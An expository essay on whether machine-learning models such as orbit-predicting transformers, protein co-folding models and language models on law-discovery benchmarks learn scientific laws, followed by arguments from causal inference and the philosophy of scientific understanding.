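Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, tested whether a neural network would infer Newton's law from orbits when the stars did vary in mass. They simulated 10 million solar systems, each with up to ten planets and a star between half and five times the Sun's mass. They then trained a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, to predict each planet's next position from its earlier ones. They divided each coordinate axis into 7,000 bins so that positions, like words, came from a fixed set.

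The network predicted orbits in new solar systems with an R² above 0.9999, where 1 is a perfect fit. When it forecast 100 steps ahead, its average squared error was roughly a thousandth of the error from assuming that the planets stayed still.

Vafa and colleagues then trained the network a little further to predict the force on each planet. In Newton's theory this is

F = G m₁ m₂ / r²

where m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the two bodies, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. If the network had been using masses and distances to predict the orbits, it should have needed only a few examples to learn the forces. The researchers gave it 1 per cent of the true forces for the planets of our own solar system, and its predictions for the rest were poor. They repeated the exercise with 10,000 simulated systems and looked for a formula that matched the network's answers.

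#### How symbolic regression finds a formula

The method they used for this is called symbolic regression. In ordinary regression, a scientist chooses a formula and a computer finds the best numbers to put in it. In symbolic regression, the computer searches for the formula as well. It combines variables, numbers and operations such as multiplication into many candidates, keeps those that fit best, changes them at random or swaps parts between them, and tests the results. A long enough formula can fit almost anything, so the program also penalises length. Given the sizes of the planets' orbits, it might try these:

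| Formula | Mars (years) | Jupiter (years) |
|---|---|---|
| T = a | 1.52 | 5.20 |
| T = a² | 2.32 | 27.07 |
| T = a√a | 1.88 | 11.87 |
| Measured | 1.88 | 11.86 |

The third formula is Kepler's rule. A longer one might match Jupiter slightly better, but not by enough to justify the extra length. The search grows quickly as formulas get longer, since ten symbols can form ten billion strings of length ten.

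#### The laws that came out

Vafa and colleagues ran the search on five samples of the network's predictions, each from a different set of solar systems, and got five different formulas, none of which resembled Newton's law. One was F ∝ cos(cos(2.19 m₁)), which does not depend on the distance to the star. As a check, they applied the search to a simple program that was given each system's true masses, positions and velocities and estimated a force from the two most similar cases in its data. This time the search found Newton's law in all five samples.

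The cosines probably mean little, because the search could use only addition, multiplication, inverses, exponentials, sines and cosines, and it had to return some formula. The change in the formula from one sample to the next is better evidence that the network did not apply one law everywhere, since one law should have produced one formula.

The comparison was somewhat unfair to the network, because a planet's own mass hardly affects its orbit and so can't be inferred from its positions. Vafa and colleagues reduced this problem by including two true forces from every test system in the training data. They also trained a network on pairs of bodies with similar masses, where both masses can be inferred from the bodies' movements. The resulting formula, F ∝ m₁/eʳ, was still wrong.

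Their experiments with the board game Othello suggest an explanation. Networks trained on lists of moves chose a legal next move more than 99 per cent of the time. After further training to reconstruct the board, the networks often put pieces in the wrong places, but the incorrect board usually allowed the same next moves as the real one. The original training had rewarded the networks only for predicting moves, not for keeping track of the whole board.

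Vafa and colleagues also tested three language models, o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, whose training text certainly included Newton's law. They gave each model the positions of a planet and ten values of the force, without saying that the values were forces, and asked it to fill in the rest. Most of the answers were poor. The test covered only five solar systems and the models are now old, but it shows that a model trained on text containing a law can still fail to recognise a case where the law applies.

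### How much a designer has to build in

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, traced much of this failure to the network's design. The 7,000 bins were one cause. The network began with an unrelated set of random numbers for each bin, so it had to learn from examples that bin 3,000 lies next to bin 3,001. Liu and colleagues examined Vafa's trained network and found that it had learned this map of the positions only roughly, with an R² of 0.86. A network can't work out a force that depends on distance if it can't tell how far apart two positions are. More data helps, but in a simpler test with waves, the network needed about 2.2 times as much data to learn an equally good map when the number of bins doubled.

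Liu and colleagues replaced the bins with ordinary coordinates and added small random errors to the positions during training, which taught the network to recover from its own mistakes. Predictions improved, but the network had learned Kepler's ellipses rather than Newton's forces. When it was given up to 100 past positions, the researchers could read the dimensions of the ellipse from its internal activity almost perfectly (R² of 0.998), and the force less well (about 0.9).

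They then allowed the network to see only the last two positions, and the result reversed. The force was now readable with an R² of 0.999 and the ellipse with about 0.9. Two positions are enough to apply Newton's laws over a short time step Δt:

next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position + acceleration × (Δt)²

The first two terms continue the planet's motion in a straight line, so the network has to supply the acceleration, which depends on gravity. Because the network has so little of the past curve to work from, calculating something like a force is easier than extending the curve.

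The network with the shorter memory predicted orbits less accurately, because the one with the longer memory fitted an ellipse to many points, which made it less sensitive to small errors. Choosing between them by accuracy would therefore have meant picking the one further from Newton's laws. This is evidence that accuracy is a poor guide to whether a model has found the law.

The reply has limits. Every star in these simulations had the same mass, so even the "Newtonian" network learned how gravity varies with distance but not with the mass of the star, and it had no way to learn that Mars would take 1.330 years to orbit a heavier one. Liu and colleagues also knew that two positions would be enough and that they should look for a force. They acknowledge that their method finds only what a researcher already has in mind. Vafa and colleagues had avoided this kind of test for another reason,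 that a network may contain information without using it.

#### A network that did lead to Newton's law

Four years earlier, a different network had led researchers to the full law. In *Rediscovering orbital mechanics with machine learning* (2022), Lemos, Jeffrey and colleagues used thirty years of NASA data on 31 bodies: the Sun, the planets and the larger moons. They built two of Newton's laws of motion into the network: force equals mass times acceleration, and two bodies push or pull on each other equally in opposite directions. The network had to learn a number for each body that acted as its mass, and how the force depended on those numbers and on distance.

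Symbolic regression then tried more than a hundred million formulas on the forces the network had learned. Newton's law of gravitation had the best combination of accuracy and simplicity, and it predicted the orbits better than the network did. When Lemos and colleagues put the formula into the network and estimated the masses again, the average error fell from about 9 per cent to 1.6 per cent. The errors were largest for bodies such as Neptune's moon Nereid, whose masses are hard to estimate because they hardly affect the motion of other bodies.

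Newton set out his laws of motion before he derived the law of gravitation from them, and Lemos and colleagues argue that nobody can discover a theory without some assumptions. The objection that their network received most of the answer in advance is therefore less serious than the objection that they knew which assumptions would work. They admit, for example, that their choice of coordinates and logarithmic scales made learning easier. An earlier result from some of the same researchers is more impressive in this respect, because the formula they found was new. *Interpretable Machine Learning in Physics* (2025), a review, describes how they used a similar method on a detailed simulation of dark matter to find a formula that predicts the concentration of dark matter from the mass of the structures around it.

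These studies make it hard for a supporter of claim (a) to treat Vafa's result as a general limit on learning from data. Liu and colleagues got part of the law by changing a few general features of the network, and Lemos and colleagues got all of it by building in some mechanics. Vafa's experiment still shows that a very large dataset and nearly perfect predictions were not enough by themselves to produce the law.

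### Proteins with altered binding sites

Biologists cannot check a protein model against one short formula, but they can change a protein and see whether the prediction changes as physics requires. Newer "co-folding" models, such as AlphaFold 3, predict the shape of a protein together with a small molecule attached to it, such as a drug. The molecule usually sits in a pocket that suits its shape and electric charge. Replacing the pocket's positively charged amino acids with negatively charged ones should prevent a negatively charged molecule from staying there.

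In 2025, Matthew Masters and colleagues ran tests of this kind for *Investigating whether deep learning models for co-folding learn the physics*, altering the amino acids in binding pockets and, separately, the chemical groups on the small molecules. The models tended to leave the molecule in place, even when the charges were clearly unfavourable or there was no longer room for it. They sometimes moved it part of the way out, so they responded somewhat to the changes. *Adversarial Sequence Mutations in AlphaFold and ESMFold Reveal Nonphysical Structural Invariance* reports a similar problem with the shapes of proteins themselves, and that the models' confidence scores were not a reliable warning.

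The way these models learn is a plausible explanation. AlphaFold gets much of its information from related sequences, and a protein with a few altered amino acids still has nearly the same related sequences. The training data also contains very few examples of pockets that have stopped binding, because when a molecule doesn't bind to a protein, there is no combined structure to put in the Protein Data Bank.

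Even if this criticism is right, the models may still be good enough for their usual work. *Large scale prospective evaluation of co-folding across 557 Mac1-ligand complexes* summarises earlier studies in which researchers searched for new drug-like molecules using either AlphaFold 2's predicted structures or experimental ones. Both kinds of structure led to similar numbers of molecules, of similar quality. This is good evidence that the predictions are useful, but weaker evidence that AlphaFold has learned the physics of binding, because the searches used separate scoring formulas, based partly on physics, to judge how well each molecule fitted. They also used natural proteins, not ones with ruined pockets.

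Mutations that ruin binding pockets also occur in patients. In some people with leukaemia, the T315I mutation replaces one amino acid in the protein that drives the cancer, and the drug imatinib can then no longer bind. A model that places molecules where they usually sit could miss this kind of change.

### Language models that look for laws

Language models are difficult to test because they may remember the answer. To avoid this, *NewtonBench* (Zheng, Tam and colleagues, 2025) altered 12 laws of physics to make 108 new ones, and placed each in three settings, for 324 tasks. For example, gravity might weaken with distance to the power of 1.5 rather than 2. Moving two objects four times further apart would then reduce the force by a factor of 8 instead of 16.

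The model chooses its own experiments. In the simplest setting, it picks two masses and a distance and receives the resulting force. In the harder settings, it gets data only on the behaviour of a larger system, such as an object in orbit, and has to work backwards to the law using other known laws. A judge, which is also a language model, decides whether the final formula has the right form.

GPT-5 did best, but its score fell sharply on the hardest tasks, and small errors in the measurements made all the models much less accurate. Letting the models run code helped the weaker ones but made some of the stronger ones worse. Those stronger models used it to refine an early guess instead of looking for a better formula.

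In *Steering Automated Scientific Discovery via Audited Epistemic Exploration*, Yu, Feng and colleagues (2026) tested three smaller models with a scaffold that records each hypothesis and the evidence for and against it. The best of them, Muse-Glimmer-30B, recovered 66.5 per cent of the laws in a simple loop and 72.1 per cent with the scaffold, the latter nearly equal to GPT-5's overall score from 2025.

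*LLM-SRBench* (2025) is a benchmark of 239 problems that gives the model a fixed table of data and no choice of experiments. Of these problems, 111 are known equations in an unfamiliar arrangement and 128 combine known terms with invented ones. Researchers have since concentrated on the problems with invented terms, because a rearranged equation may still prompt a model to recall the original. *Learning to Design SR Solvers* (2026) reports the best recent score on these. It used open-weight models, which are weaker than the leading commercial ones. A standard symbolic regression program without a language model recovered only 5.2 per cent. *Influence-Guided Symbolic Regression* (2026) found accuracies below 10 per cent for every method it tried on the benchmark.

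*Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested stronger models, including GPT-6 and Claude Opus 5.5. Its benchmark, SciLaws-Bench, contains 118 problems from current research, each in two versions. In one, the model looks for a formula that fits real data. In the other, it experiments on a simulated world in which the researchers have added something new to a published law.

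| Test | Model | Laws recovered | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| NewtonBench, all tasks | GPT-5 | 72.9% | Zheng and colleagues |
| NewtonBench, hardest tasks | GPT-5 | 29.9% | Zheng and colleagues |
| NewtonBench, all tasks | Muse-Glimmer-30B with scaffold | 72.1% | Yu and colleagues |
| NewtonBench, hardest tasks | Muse-Glimmer-30B with scaffold | 16.7% | Yu and colleagues |
| LLM-SRBench, best result in 2025 | Various | 31% | *LLM-SRBench* |
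| LLM-SRBench, invented terms | Qwen3-Coder | 12.7% | *Learning to Design SR Solvers* |
| SciLaws-Bench, simulated worlds | GPT-6 | 42% | Huang and colleagues |

The scores are not comparable across benchmarks, and some published results use a different criterion for success. *Coupled Harness--Model Evolution for Scientific Equation Discovery* (2026), for instance, treats an LLM-SRBench problem as solved if the formula's predictions are close enough, whatever its form. That standard is easier to meet without any scientific knowledge. *Library Reachability in LSR-Synth* (2026) found that a fixed list of formulas, compiled without such knowledge, reaches a large fraction of the problems with invented terms.

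#### Better predictions without better laws

Several of these studies measured prediction and discovery separately, and the two often failed to improve together. In *Explore, Then Commit*, Mandve and Fernando (2026) gave GPT-4.1 a more disciplined procedure for choosing its experiments on NewtonBench. On tasks of medium difficulty, its prediction error fell from 0.626 to 0.149, but the share of laws it recovered rose only from 37.5 to 43.1 per cent. Yu and colleagues found a similar gap in simulated worlds with unfamiliar laws of motion. Their scaffold cut Gemini 3.7 Flash's prediction error to a tenth of its previous level, while the score for its written explanations fell slightly, from 0.539 to 0.506.

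Huang and colleagues compared the formulas that different models proposed for the same real data. They checked how well each formula fitted the data and whether it met requirements from the scientific literature. In one nuclear physics problem, the best-fitting formula contained a peak that does not exist. Over more than 9,000 comparisons, the better-fitting formula was also the more scientifically valid one 53.6 per cent of the time, counting ties as half, compared with the 50 per cent expected by chance.

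Fit was more informative about a model's general ability. The models that fitted the real data best on average also tended to recover the most hidden laws in the simulated worlds, with a correlation of 0.83. But across problems for GPT-6 alone, the correlation was only 0.06. Part of this gap is expected, because the real and simulated versions of a problem use different data and a different law. Still, a model that predicts well seems worth taking seriously, though its record is weak evidence for any particular law it proposes.

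Recovering a familiar law can also hide a model's failure to find what is new. All fourteen models recovered the published Beer–Lambert law, which describes how a substance absorbs light, but none found everything that Huang and colleagues had added to it.

*EurekaBench* (2026) comes closer to real research by assessing what scientists could learn from a proposed mechanism, such as one for how ice shelves flow. The strongest agents were about as accurate as human scientists but scored much lower on insight, which the paper attributes to an excessive focus on accuracy. This result supports the same conclusion as the others, but it needs more caution because insight is harder to score than a formula.

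### Evidence that a model holds a law

Good predictions for new cases are evidence of a law only if the new cases change something that the old ones held fixed. Vafa's network succeeded on solar systems that were not in its training data, but their stars and orbits fell within the same range as those it was trained on. A single moon of Jupiter is a much more severe test of Kepler's formula than a thousand more planets around the Sun, because the moon orbits a different body.

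Predicting the effect of a deliberate change to the system is a stronger test. If the Sun's mass suddenly doubled, the Earth would be moving too slowly to stay in its present orbit and would fall inwards. Newton's laws predict that it would follow an ellipse whose closest point to the Sun was a third of its present distance, and that the year would last about 141 days. A network that only continued the old ellipse would predict no change. Masters and colleagues tested protein models in a similar way by altering the binding pockets.

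Benchmarks could score a system on its forecasts for interventions it has not yet seen, as *Model Discovery Agent* (2026) does, without requiring its equation to match a hidden one. A different but equally good formula would then get credit, and no language model would be needed to decide whether two equations are the same.

A compact formula is useful because other people can check it and apply it to new cases, as Lemos and colleagues did when they used theirs to improve their estimates of the masses. But having a compact formula isn't enough to show that a model has found the law, since T² = a³ is compact and leaves out the mass of the star. A formula doesn't seem necessary either. If a network correctly predicted what would happen around heavier stars, around double stars and after a sudden change in mass, it would be reasonable to say that it had learned gravity, even if nobody had extracted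 the formula. A scientist would still want the formula, because it would show where else to test the network.

Even a law that passes all these tests may hold only over the range people have tried. Newton's law failed for Mercury, but only by 43 seconds of arc per century, a little more than a hundredth of a degree.

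## The argument that data alone cannot give scientific understanding

Vafa's network predicted orbits almost perfectly without learning Newton's law. Some researchers think there is a general reason for failures like this, and that no amount of data can give understanding by itself. Their argument runs as follows:

1. Data-driven models learn only associations, meaning which values tend to occur together.
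2. Understanding a system requires knowing what would happen under interventions and in conditions that nobody has observed.
3. Associations do not determine what would happen under interventions.
4. A system that understands therefore needs something beyond data.

The claim that associations do not determine the effects of interventions resembles the warning that correlation is not causation, but it is more precise, and a small example can prove it.

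### Two systems with identical observations

Suppose a biologist examines two genes, X and Y, in a large number of cells. Each gene is active in half the cells, and the two genes are in the same state in 90 per cent of them:

| | Y inactive | Y active |
|---|---|---|
| X inactive | 45% | 5% |
| X active | 5% | 45% |

If 1 stands for active, the chance that Y is active in a cell where X is active is

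P(Y = 1 | X = 1) = 0.45 / 0.50 = 0.9

At least two mechanisms would produce this table. X may control Y, so that Y copies X's state nine times out of ten, or Y may control X in the same way. Now suppose the biologist switches X on in every cell. Judea Pearl, a computer scientist who developed much of the mathematics of causation, writes this intervention as do(X = 1). The two mechanisms lead to different results:

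- If X controls Y, P(Y = 1 | do(X = 1)) = 0.9
- If Y controls X, P(Y = 1 | do(X = 1)) = 0.5

In the second case, the biologist has overridden Y's control of X without affecting Y, so Y stays active in half the cells. The result would also be 0.5 if a third gene controlled both X and Y.

The table does narrow the possibilities. X was already active in half the cells, and switching it on changes nothing there, so at least 45 per cent of all cells will have Y active. Nobody has seen the other half with X switched on, and Y might become active in all of them or in none, so the total share of cells with Y active lies between 45 and 95 per cent. Observing a million more cells would make these limits more exact but would not bring them closer together.

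### The causal hierarchy theorem

Pearl sorts questions about causes into three layers, which he calls seeing, doing and imagining. Seeing covers questions such as what a symptom suggests about a disease. Doing covers questions such as whether an aspirin would cure a headache. Imagining covers questions such as whether the aspirin cured yesterday's headache, which depends on what would have happened to the same person without the pill.

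*On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (2020), by Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues, gives an invented example in which a drug appears to save lives but would lower overall survival if everyone took it. Of the patients who took the drug, 74 per cent survived, compared with 32 per cent of those who did not. But if doctors gave it to everyone, only 25 per cent would survive, and if they gave it to nobody, 40 per cent would. A quarter of the patients have a natural resistance to the disease, and the drug helps them but kills the rest. Nearly all the resistant patients also have high blood pressure, and doctors mostly prescribe the drug to people with high blood pressure, so the patients who take it are mostly the ones it helps.

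In this example, the question about imagining is how many of the untreated patients who died would have lived if they had taken the drug. No experiment could answer it, and Bareinboim and his colleagues could calculate the answer, about 2 per cent, only because they had invented the whole mechanism.

Their causal hierarchy theorem generalises the point. For almost every system of causes, complete knowledge of one layer leaves some questions in the next layer open. The theorem has these conditions:

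- The system has a finite number of variables, each with a finite number of values.
- Causes do not run in a loop, so no variable affects itself by way of others.
- "Almost every" means that the chance of picking an exception at random is zero.
- The investigator knows nothing about the system except the data.

Genes often regulate one another in loops, but researchers can usually get round the ban on loops by treating a gene today and the same gene tomorrow as separate variables. The words "almost every" are a bigger concern, because the laws of nature were not chosen at random and real systems may be among the exceptions. For instance, if Y always copies X, experiments are enough to answer the questions about imagining. But the step from seeing to doing has no exceptions, because for any system, a mathematician can construct another that produces the same observations and responds differently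 to some intervention.

The last condition matters most in practice, because scientists usually know something about the system. Suppose someone knows that the doctors chose whom to treat by blood pressure and by nothing else that affects survival. The survival rates in the invented example, worked out separately for the two groups, are:

| Blood pressure | Share of patients | Survived with drug | Survived without drug |
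|---|---|---|---|
| High | 24% | 100% | 70% |
| Normal | 76% | 2% | 31% |

Averaging each column, weighted by group size, gives about 25 per cent with the drug and 40 per cent without it. These are the correct effects of treating everyone and treating nobody, and they come entirely from observations and one assumption. If the doctors had also taken the patients' age into account, the same calculation could have been wrong, and the table would not have shown the error. *Causal Inference* (2025), a review of the field's main methods, describes the subject as needing assumptions beyond those of ordinary statistics.

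### Anderson and Sutton on the other side

In June 2008 Chris Anderson, then the editor of Wired, argued in *The End of Theory* (Anderson, 2008) that science could manage with associations. He wrote that forming a hypothesis, building a model and testing it was becoming obsolete, because "with enough data, the numbers speak for themselves". He gave two examples. Google could rank web pages by counting links, without knowing why one was better than another, and Craig Venter had found thousands of unknown species by sequencing DNA from seawater, without looking at the organisms. Anderson also thought that physicists had run out of experiments they could afford, and that biologists were getting further from a model that could explain life.

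Scientists' response was mostly hostile. Princeton CITP's *The End of Theory?* (2008), a post on a technology policy blog, called the essay a new low for the magazine. The physicist Sean Carroll accepted that huge datasets call for new methods, and in *What Good is a Theory?* (2008) he described how particle physicists deal with theirs. The Large Hadron Collider would produce about 10 petabytes of data a second, but physicists would store only about 15 petabytes a year, equivalent to a second and a half of output. They have to decide in advance which collisions are worth keeping, and they use theory to do it.

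Anderson's own examples are weaker than they look. Counting links works as long as people keep making links for the same reasons, but to find out whether a new page design will bring more visitors, an internet company runs an experiment, showing the design to a random half of its users. Venter's result was a real discovery, but it established only that the species exist, and Anderson conceded that Venter could say almost nothing else about them.

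A better test came a few months after the essay appeared, when Google began to estimate levels of flu from what people typed into its search engine. In the winter of 2012–13 the estimates rose to about twice the official figure for visits to doctors. David Lazer and colleagues argued in *Science* in 2014 that part of the trouble came from Google's own changes to the search engine, which had altered what people searched for. Google had intervened in the system it was observing, and the old association between searches and flu no longer held.

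People often cite Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, in support of the same view, but his claim is different. In *The Bitter Lesson*, Sutton (2019) reviewed 70 years of AI research and found a recurring pattern. Researchers built their own knowledge into a program, which helped at first but later held it back, and a more general method with more computing power overtook it. The program that beat the world chess champion in 1997 relied on massive search, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to capture how people understand chess. The same happened in Go twenty years later, and also in speech and image recognition. Sutton concluded that AI should be able to "discover like we can" rather than contain what people have already discovered.

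Sutton's argument does not imply that passive data is enough. He recommends two methods, search and learning, and a Go program that plays against itself is constantly intervening, because it tries moves and observes the results. Sutton could accept that associations do not determine the effects of interventions, but he objects to people supplying the missing knowledge by hand.

The roboticist Rodney Brooks replied within a week in *A Better Lesson* (2019), arguing that Sutton had overlooked how much human ingenuity remained in the successful systems. Networks that recognise images, for example, are designed to treat an object the same way wherever it appears in the picture. Sutton mentions this design but regards it as a small remnant. In *HOISTED/CROSSPOST* (2025), the economist Brad DeLong accepts the historical pattern but asks how far it extends. A plausible answer is that it extends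 to problems where a computer can make many attempts quickly and find out at once how they went. A Go program can do this because it has the exact rules of Go and can play millions of games overnight, whereas no one has a comparable set of rules for a cell, and a single experiment on one can take weeks.

### Whether models learn only associations

The premise that data-driven models learn only associations is true in a narrow sense, since they are trained to match patterns in their data, but those data may come from experiments. If a biologist switched on X in half the cells in a dataset, and the dataset records which half, the association between switching on X and finding Y active is the effect of the intervention. Models that predict how cells respond to altered genes learn from such data.

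Text also contains experiments. In *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models*, Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2023) point out that the experimental results in a scientific paper are still experimental results for someone who only reads the paper. They were answering Pearl, who had argued that a system that only optimises some property of its data stays at the level of seeing, no matter which property it optimises. Pearl (2018) lists seven tasks that he thinks such systems cannot do.

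To test this, Lampinen and his colleagues simulated systems of five variables, A to E, with different causal links each time. An expert program set each variable in turn, observed the effects, and used the results to maximize one chosen variable. An agent then learned to copy recordings of the expert. D never influenced E in the recordings, but it was a major influence on E in the test, where the agent could make its own interventions. The agent scored close to the maximum. Its choices also matched the expert's better than simpler rules did, such as repeating the action that had given the highest value or relying on correlations.

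The researchers tried something similar with Chinchilla, a language model trained only to predict the next word. It had to find out by experiment whether colour, shape or texture earned a reward. The prompt contained four worked examples, in which the answer was always one of the same two properties. The model could still identify the third property when that was the one rewarded, but only if the examples included explanations or written reasoning.

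Pearl's argument is therefore wrong about what a model can learn from a fixed set of data, but the theorem still holds. The agent learned from its recordings how to experiment, but it learned that D affects E only by running experiments. The systems were small and free of loops, with few possible experiments, so the results do not show how well this would work in a laboratory. A language model trained on reports of clinical trials can describe what a drug does without running a trial, but it has no such reports for a drug that nobody has tested.

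### What a competent agent must have learned

In *Robust agents learn causal world models*, Richens and Everitt (2024) proved that if an agent continues to make good decisions across a large enough range of changes to its surroundings, it must have learned an approximate model of the causes at work. This holds however the agent was trained.

The two genes show how the proof works. Suppose an agent knows that a biologist has just switched X on, and can pay £1 for a ticket that returns £1.50 if Y is active. If X controls Y, the ticket is worth 0.9 × £1.50 = £1.35 on average, and the agent should buy it. If Y controls X, the ticket is worth only 75p. An agent that chooses correctly must somehow have the information about which gene controls the other. An observer could work out the probability itself by varying the price and noting where the agent stops buying. Richens and Everitt did this for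 whole networks of causes by finding the mixtures of interventions at which the best decision changes.

The result assumes demanding conditions. The agent must cope with changes to every relevant variable, its decisions must not change the environment in ways that affect the outcome, and the best decision must depend on the environment. If the agent's decisions are slightly worse than the best possible, the model an observer can recover from them will be slightly wrong and may omit weak causes.

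Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, relaxed one of these requirements by proving a related result for agents that do well on average across a set of tasks but may do badly on some. An observer can use such an agent's choices to work out the effects of its possible actions, but not to answer questions about imagining. Nayebi also notes that no theorem of this kind can show that an agent must learn a distinction its tasks never test. *General agents contain world models* (2025) similarly showed that an agent that looks only one step ahead can make the best decisions without a world model.

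These theorems strongly support the link between causal knowledge and competence in new conditions. They also help to explain why a protein model can be excellent on natural proteins and still place a drug molecule in a binding pocket that can no longer hold it, since most of its training and testing never required it to handle such cases. But they give little reason to think that scale will replace experiments. Richens and Everitt state that an agent cannot learn a causal model if its training data are consistent with more than one.

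### Experiments, assumptions and reasoning

The argument is sound if "data" means passive observations and nobody adds any assumptions. But then it establishes only that understanding requires experiments or assumptions, which is a much weaker claim than that explicit reasoning is needed.

A very simple machine could settle the question about the two genes. It would switch X on in 20 cells and count how many had Y active. The expected number is 18 if X controls Y and 10 if it does not. A machine that reported that X controls Y whenever it counted 15 or more would be wrong about 2 per cent of the time if X had no effect, and about 1 per cent if X did control Y. Twenty experiments would therefore answer a question that a million observations could not, and the machine would not have to form a hypothesis or explain its steps. Someone would have had to reason to design it, but a program could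 learn much the same procedure by trial and error.

Reasoning becomes more valuable when there are too many experiments to try. Human cells have about 20,000 genes, so there are more than a trillion sets of three to test. A biologist with some idea of the mechanism can rule out nearly all of them. This is a good reason to expect systems that reason to discover more for the same money, but it is an argument about efficiency. Someone could still find a network that picks promising experiments just as well without giving reasons.

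Assumptions do not have to be explicit either. AlphaFold's designers built theirs into the structure of the network. But stating assumptions lets other people challenge them. In the drug example, a colleague who knew that the doctors also considered age could object only if the analyst had said that they based treatment on blood pressure alone.

### Gomes on assumptions and Duraisamy on experiments

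Two current critics of purely data-driven science emphasise different remedies. Gomes mainly wants to build scientific knowledge into the model as assumptions. She places methods on a continuum, with models that map inputs to outputs by correlation at one end and systems that manipulate explicit knowledge at the other. She thinks most scientific problems belong nearer the knowledge end.

Her simplest demonstration uses Sudoku. Her group overlaid two handwritten puzzles, one in digits and one in letters, and asked a network to separate them. The network received examples of single symbols and the rule that no symbol may repeat in a row, column or block, but no solved mixtures. It did better than networks trained on labelled mixtures. Her group's crystal networks use the same method, with the physics of crystals in place of the rules of Sudoku. Among the bismuth, copper and vanadium oxides,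 these networks revealed a mixture of three compounds that absorbs and uses light better than the standard material. Researchers had assumed that mixtures perform worse.

The rules of Sudoku are certainly correct, and Bragg's law is nearly as certain, but nobody can be that sure of the rules at the edge of a science. A network built in 1900 with the equipartition theorem as a fixed rule would have overestimated the heat capacity of nitrogen by 40 per cent. Gomes reasonably answers that scientists use their theories to find small inconsistencies and then revise the theories. A system that follows her approach must therefore be able to abandon rules its designers built in, which is difficult if training strictly enforces them. She acknowledges that combining physical laws with neural networks remains hard, and that many such models are opaque and sometimes break the laws anyway.

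Karthik Duraisamy of the University of Michigan puts more weight on experiments. In *Active Inference AI Systems for Scientific Discovery*, he argues that larger models can master any pattern in their training data but are "fundamentally limited to learning correlational structures". He thinks knowledge of what interventions do has to come from acting on the world or on a reliable causal model of it. He proposes systems that try out ideas in an internal model, test them in simulations and laboratories, and revise the model when the results are surprising. He expects this process always to need human judgement, because experimental results are often ambiguous.

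Lampinen's results count against the claim that fixed data can never contain knowledge of interventions. Even if that claim is false, there is still a case for testing ideas against the world, because a new question may have no answer in any existing dataset.

Gomes and Duraisamy also disagree about what current models lack. Gomes uses the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's distinction between fast, intuitive thought and slow, deliberate thought. She says discovery relies heavily on the slow kind, which she identifies with reasoning. Duraisamy calls reasoning the fast part, in which a thinker moves quickly through patterns that someone has already found. He thinks language models are often good at this but poor at the slow exploration that produces new patterns. If he is right, better step-by-step reasoning would not solve the main problem.

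### What philosophers mean by understanding

The premise that understanding requires knowledge of interventions can also be disputed, because philosophers do not agree on what understanding is. Carl Hempel, who did much to define scientific explanation, regarded understanding as a feeling that accompanies good science and has no importance of its own. Kelvin thought he understood something in physics if he could make a mechanical model of it. Others have taken understanding to mean being able to picture a process, or bringing many facts under one principle.

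Henk de Regt and Dennis Dieks tried to accommodate all these views in *A Contextual Approach to Scientific Understanding* (2005), which proposed that scientists understand a phenomenon when they have an intelligible theory of it. A theory is intelligible to them if they can recognise its characteristic consequences without exact calculations. For example, someone who thinks of a gas as moving molecules can see that heating a sealed can will raise the pressure, because the molecules will hit the walls harder and more often. Mechanical models and pictures are tools for gaining this ability, and different scientists may need different tools. Christiaan Huygens found it absurd that bodies could attract each other across empty space, but physicists a century later used the idea with ease.

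On this account, a theory need not be true to provide understanding. De Regt (2015) argues in *Scientific understanding* that understanding depends on whether scientists can use the theory to make predictions, so idealised and even fictional models can provide it. That seems right for Newton's theory of gravity, which is not exactly true but still explains the tides.

The account gives less support to explicit reasoning than one might expect. Seeing a consequence without working through it is closer to trained intuition than to a chain of stated steps, and physicists acquire this ability largely by solving hundreds of problems. A neural network also improves by working through examples, but the physicist has a theory to apply, and it is often unclear whether a network has anything similar. Failing the test would not prove that a machine lacks understanding. *Understanding Scientific Understanding*,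 a review of de Regt's book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, observes that the criterion offers only sufficient conditions, so theories may be intelligible in other ways.

A better argument for explicitness is that science is a shared activity. *The Illusion of Depth of Understanding* treats the ability to predict what would happen in other circumstances as one sign of understanding, but not enough for science. An experienced mechanic, for example, can sometimes predict how a machine will behave without being able to put that knowledge into words. Scientists also have to explain what they know to others, so their results must be explicit, even though they may have reached them by a hunch.

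#### Three roles for AI

In *On scientific understanding with artificial intelligence* (2022), Krenn, Pollice and colleagues applied de Regt and Dieks's account to computers. They collected dozens of stories from scientists who had gained new ideas with a computer's help, and distinguished three roles for computers.

A computer can help people understand something without understanding it itself. It can act as a microscope, showing people what they cannot observe directly. Simulations of the virus that causes COVID-19, for example, revealed that the sugar molecules on its spike protein do more than biologists had thought. A computer can also be a source of inspiration. A computer search for the structure of ammonia under high pressure found alternating layers of NH₂ and NH₄ where chemists expected ordinary NH₃. The researchers recognised this as a familiar process from acid-base chemistry,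 and could then apply the idea to other substances without a simulation.

In the remaining role, the computer itself understands. Krenn and his colleagues found no example of this in 2022. They proposed two conditions, which *Speculative Exploration on the Concept of Artificial Agents Conducting Autonomous Research* (2023) discusses. The machine should be able to see the consequences of a theory in new situations without complete calculations, and to pass its understanding on to a human expert. Language models now explain established theories to people every day, so the harder test is a theory that no person had thought of. The 2023 paper adds that a machine might give people new understanding without having any itself, as happened with the ammonia.

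### Whether a science that only predicts would lack anything

Krenn and his colleagues imagine an oracle whose predictions are always correct, on questions such as the outcome of a particle collision, the outcome of a chemical reaction or the function of a protein. They say it would not satisfy scientists, who would want to know how the predictions arise. They regard AlphaFold as a limited oracle, which might help people understand protein folding but does not explain it.

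The imagined oracle answers questions about experiments, so it knows the effects of interventions. If understanding required only that, the oracle would understand everything it was asked about. Anyone who feels that something is still missing must therefore have a stricter standard for understanding than the one in the premise about interventions.

In *The Fabric of Reality* (1997), the physicist David Deutsch gave a practical reason for wanting more than predictions. He argued that an oracle could predict that a spacecraft would explode on launch, but couldn't show how to design one that wouldn't. It would save only the cost of the test flight. Fast computers have weakened this objection, because a program can test millions of designs with an oracle and keep the best. But a protein of 100 amino acids has about 10¹³⁰ possible sequences, so the program still needs some guidance about where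 to look.

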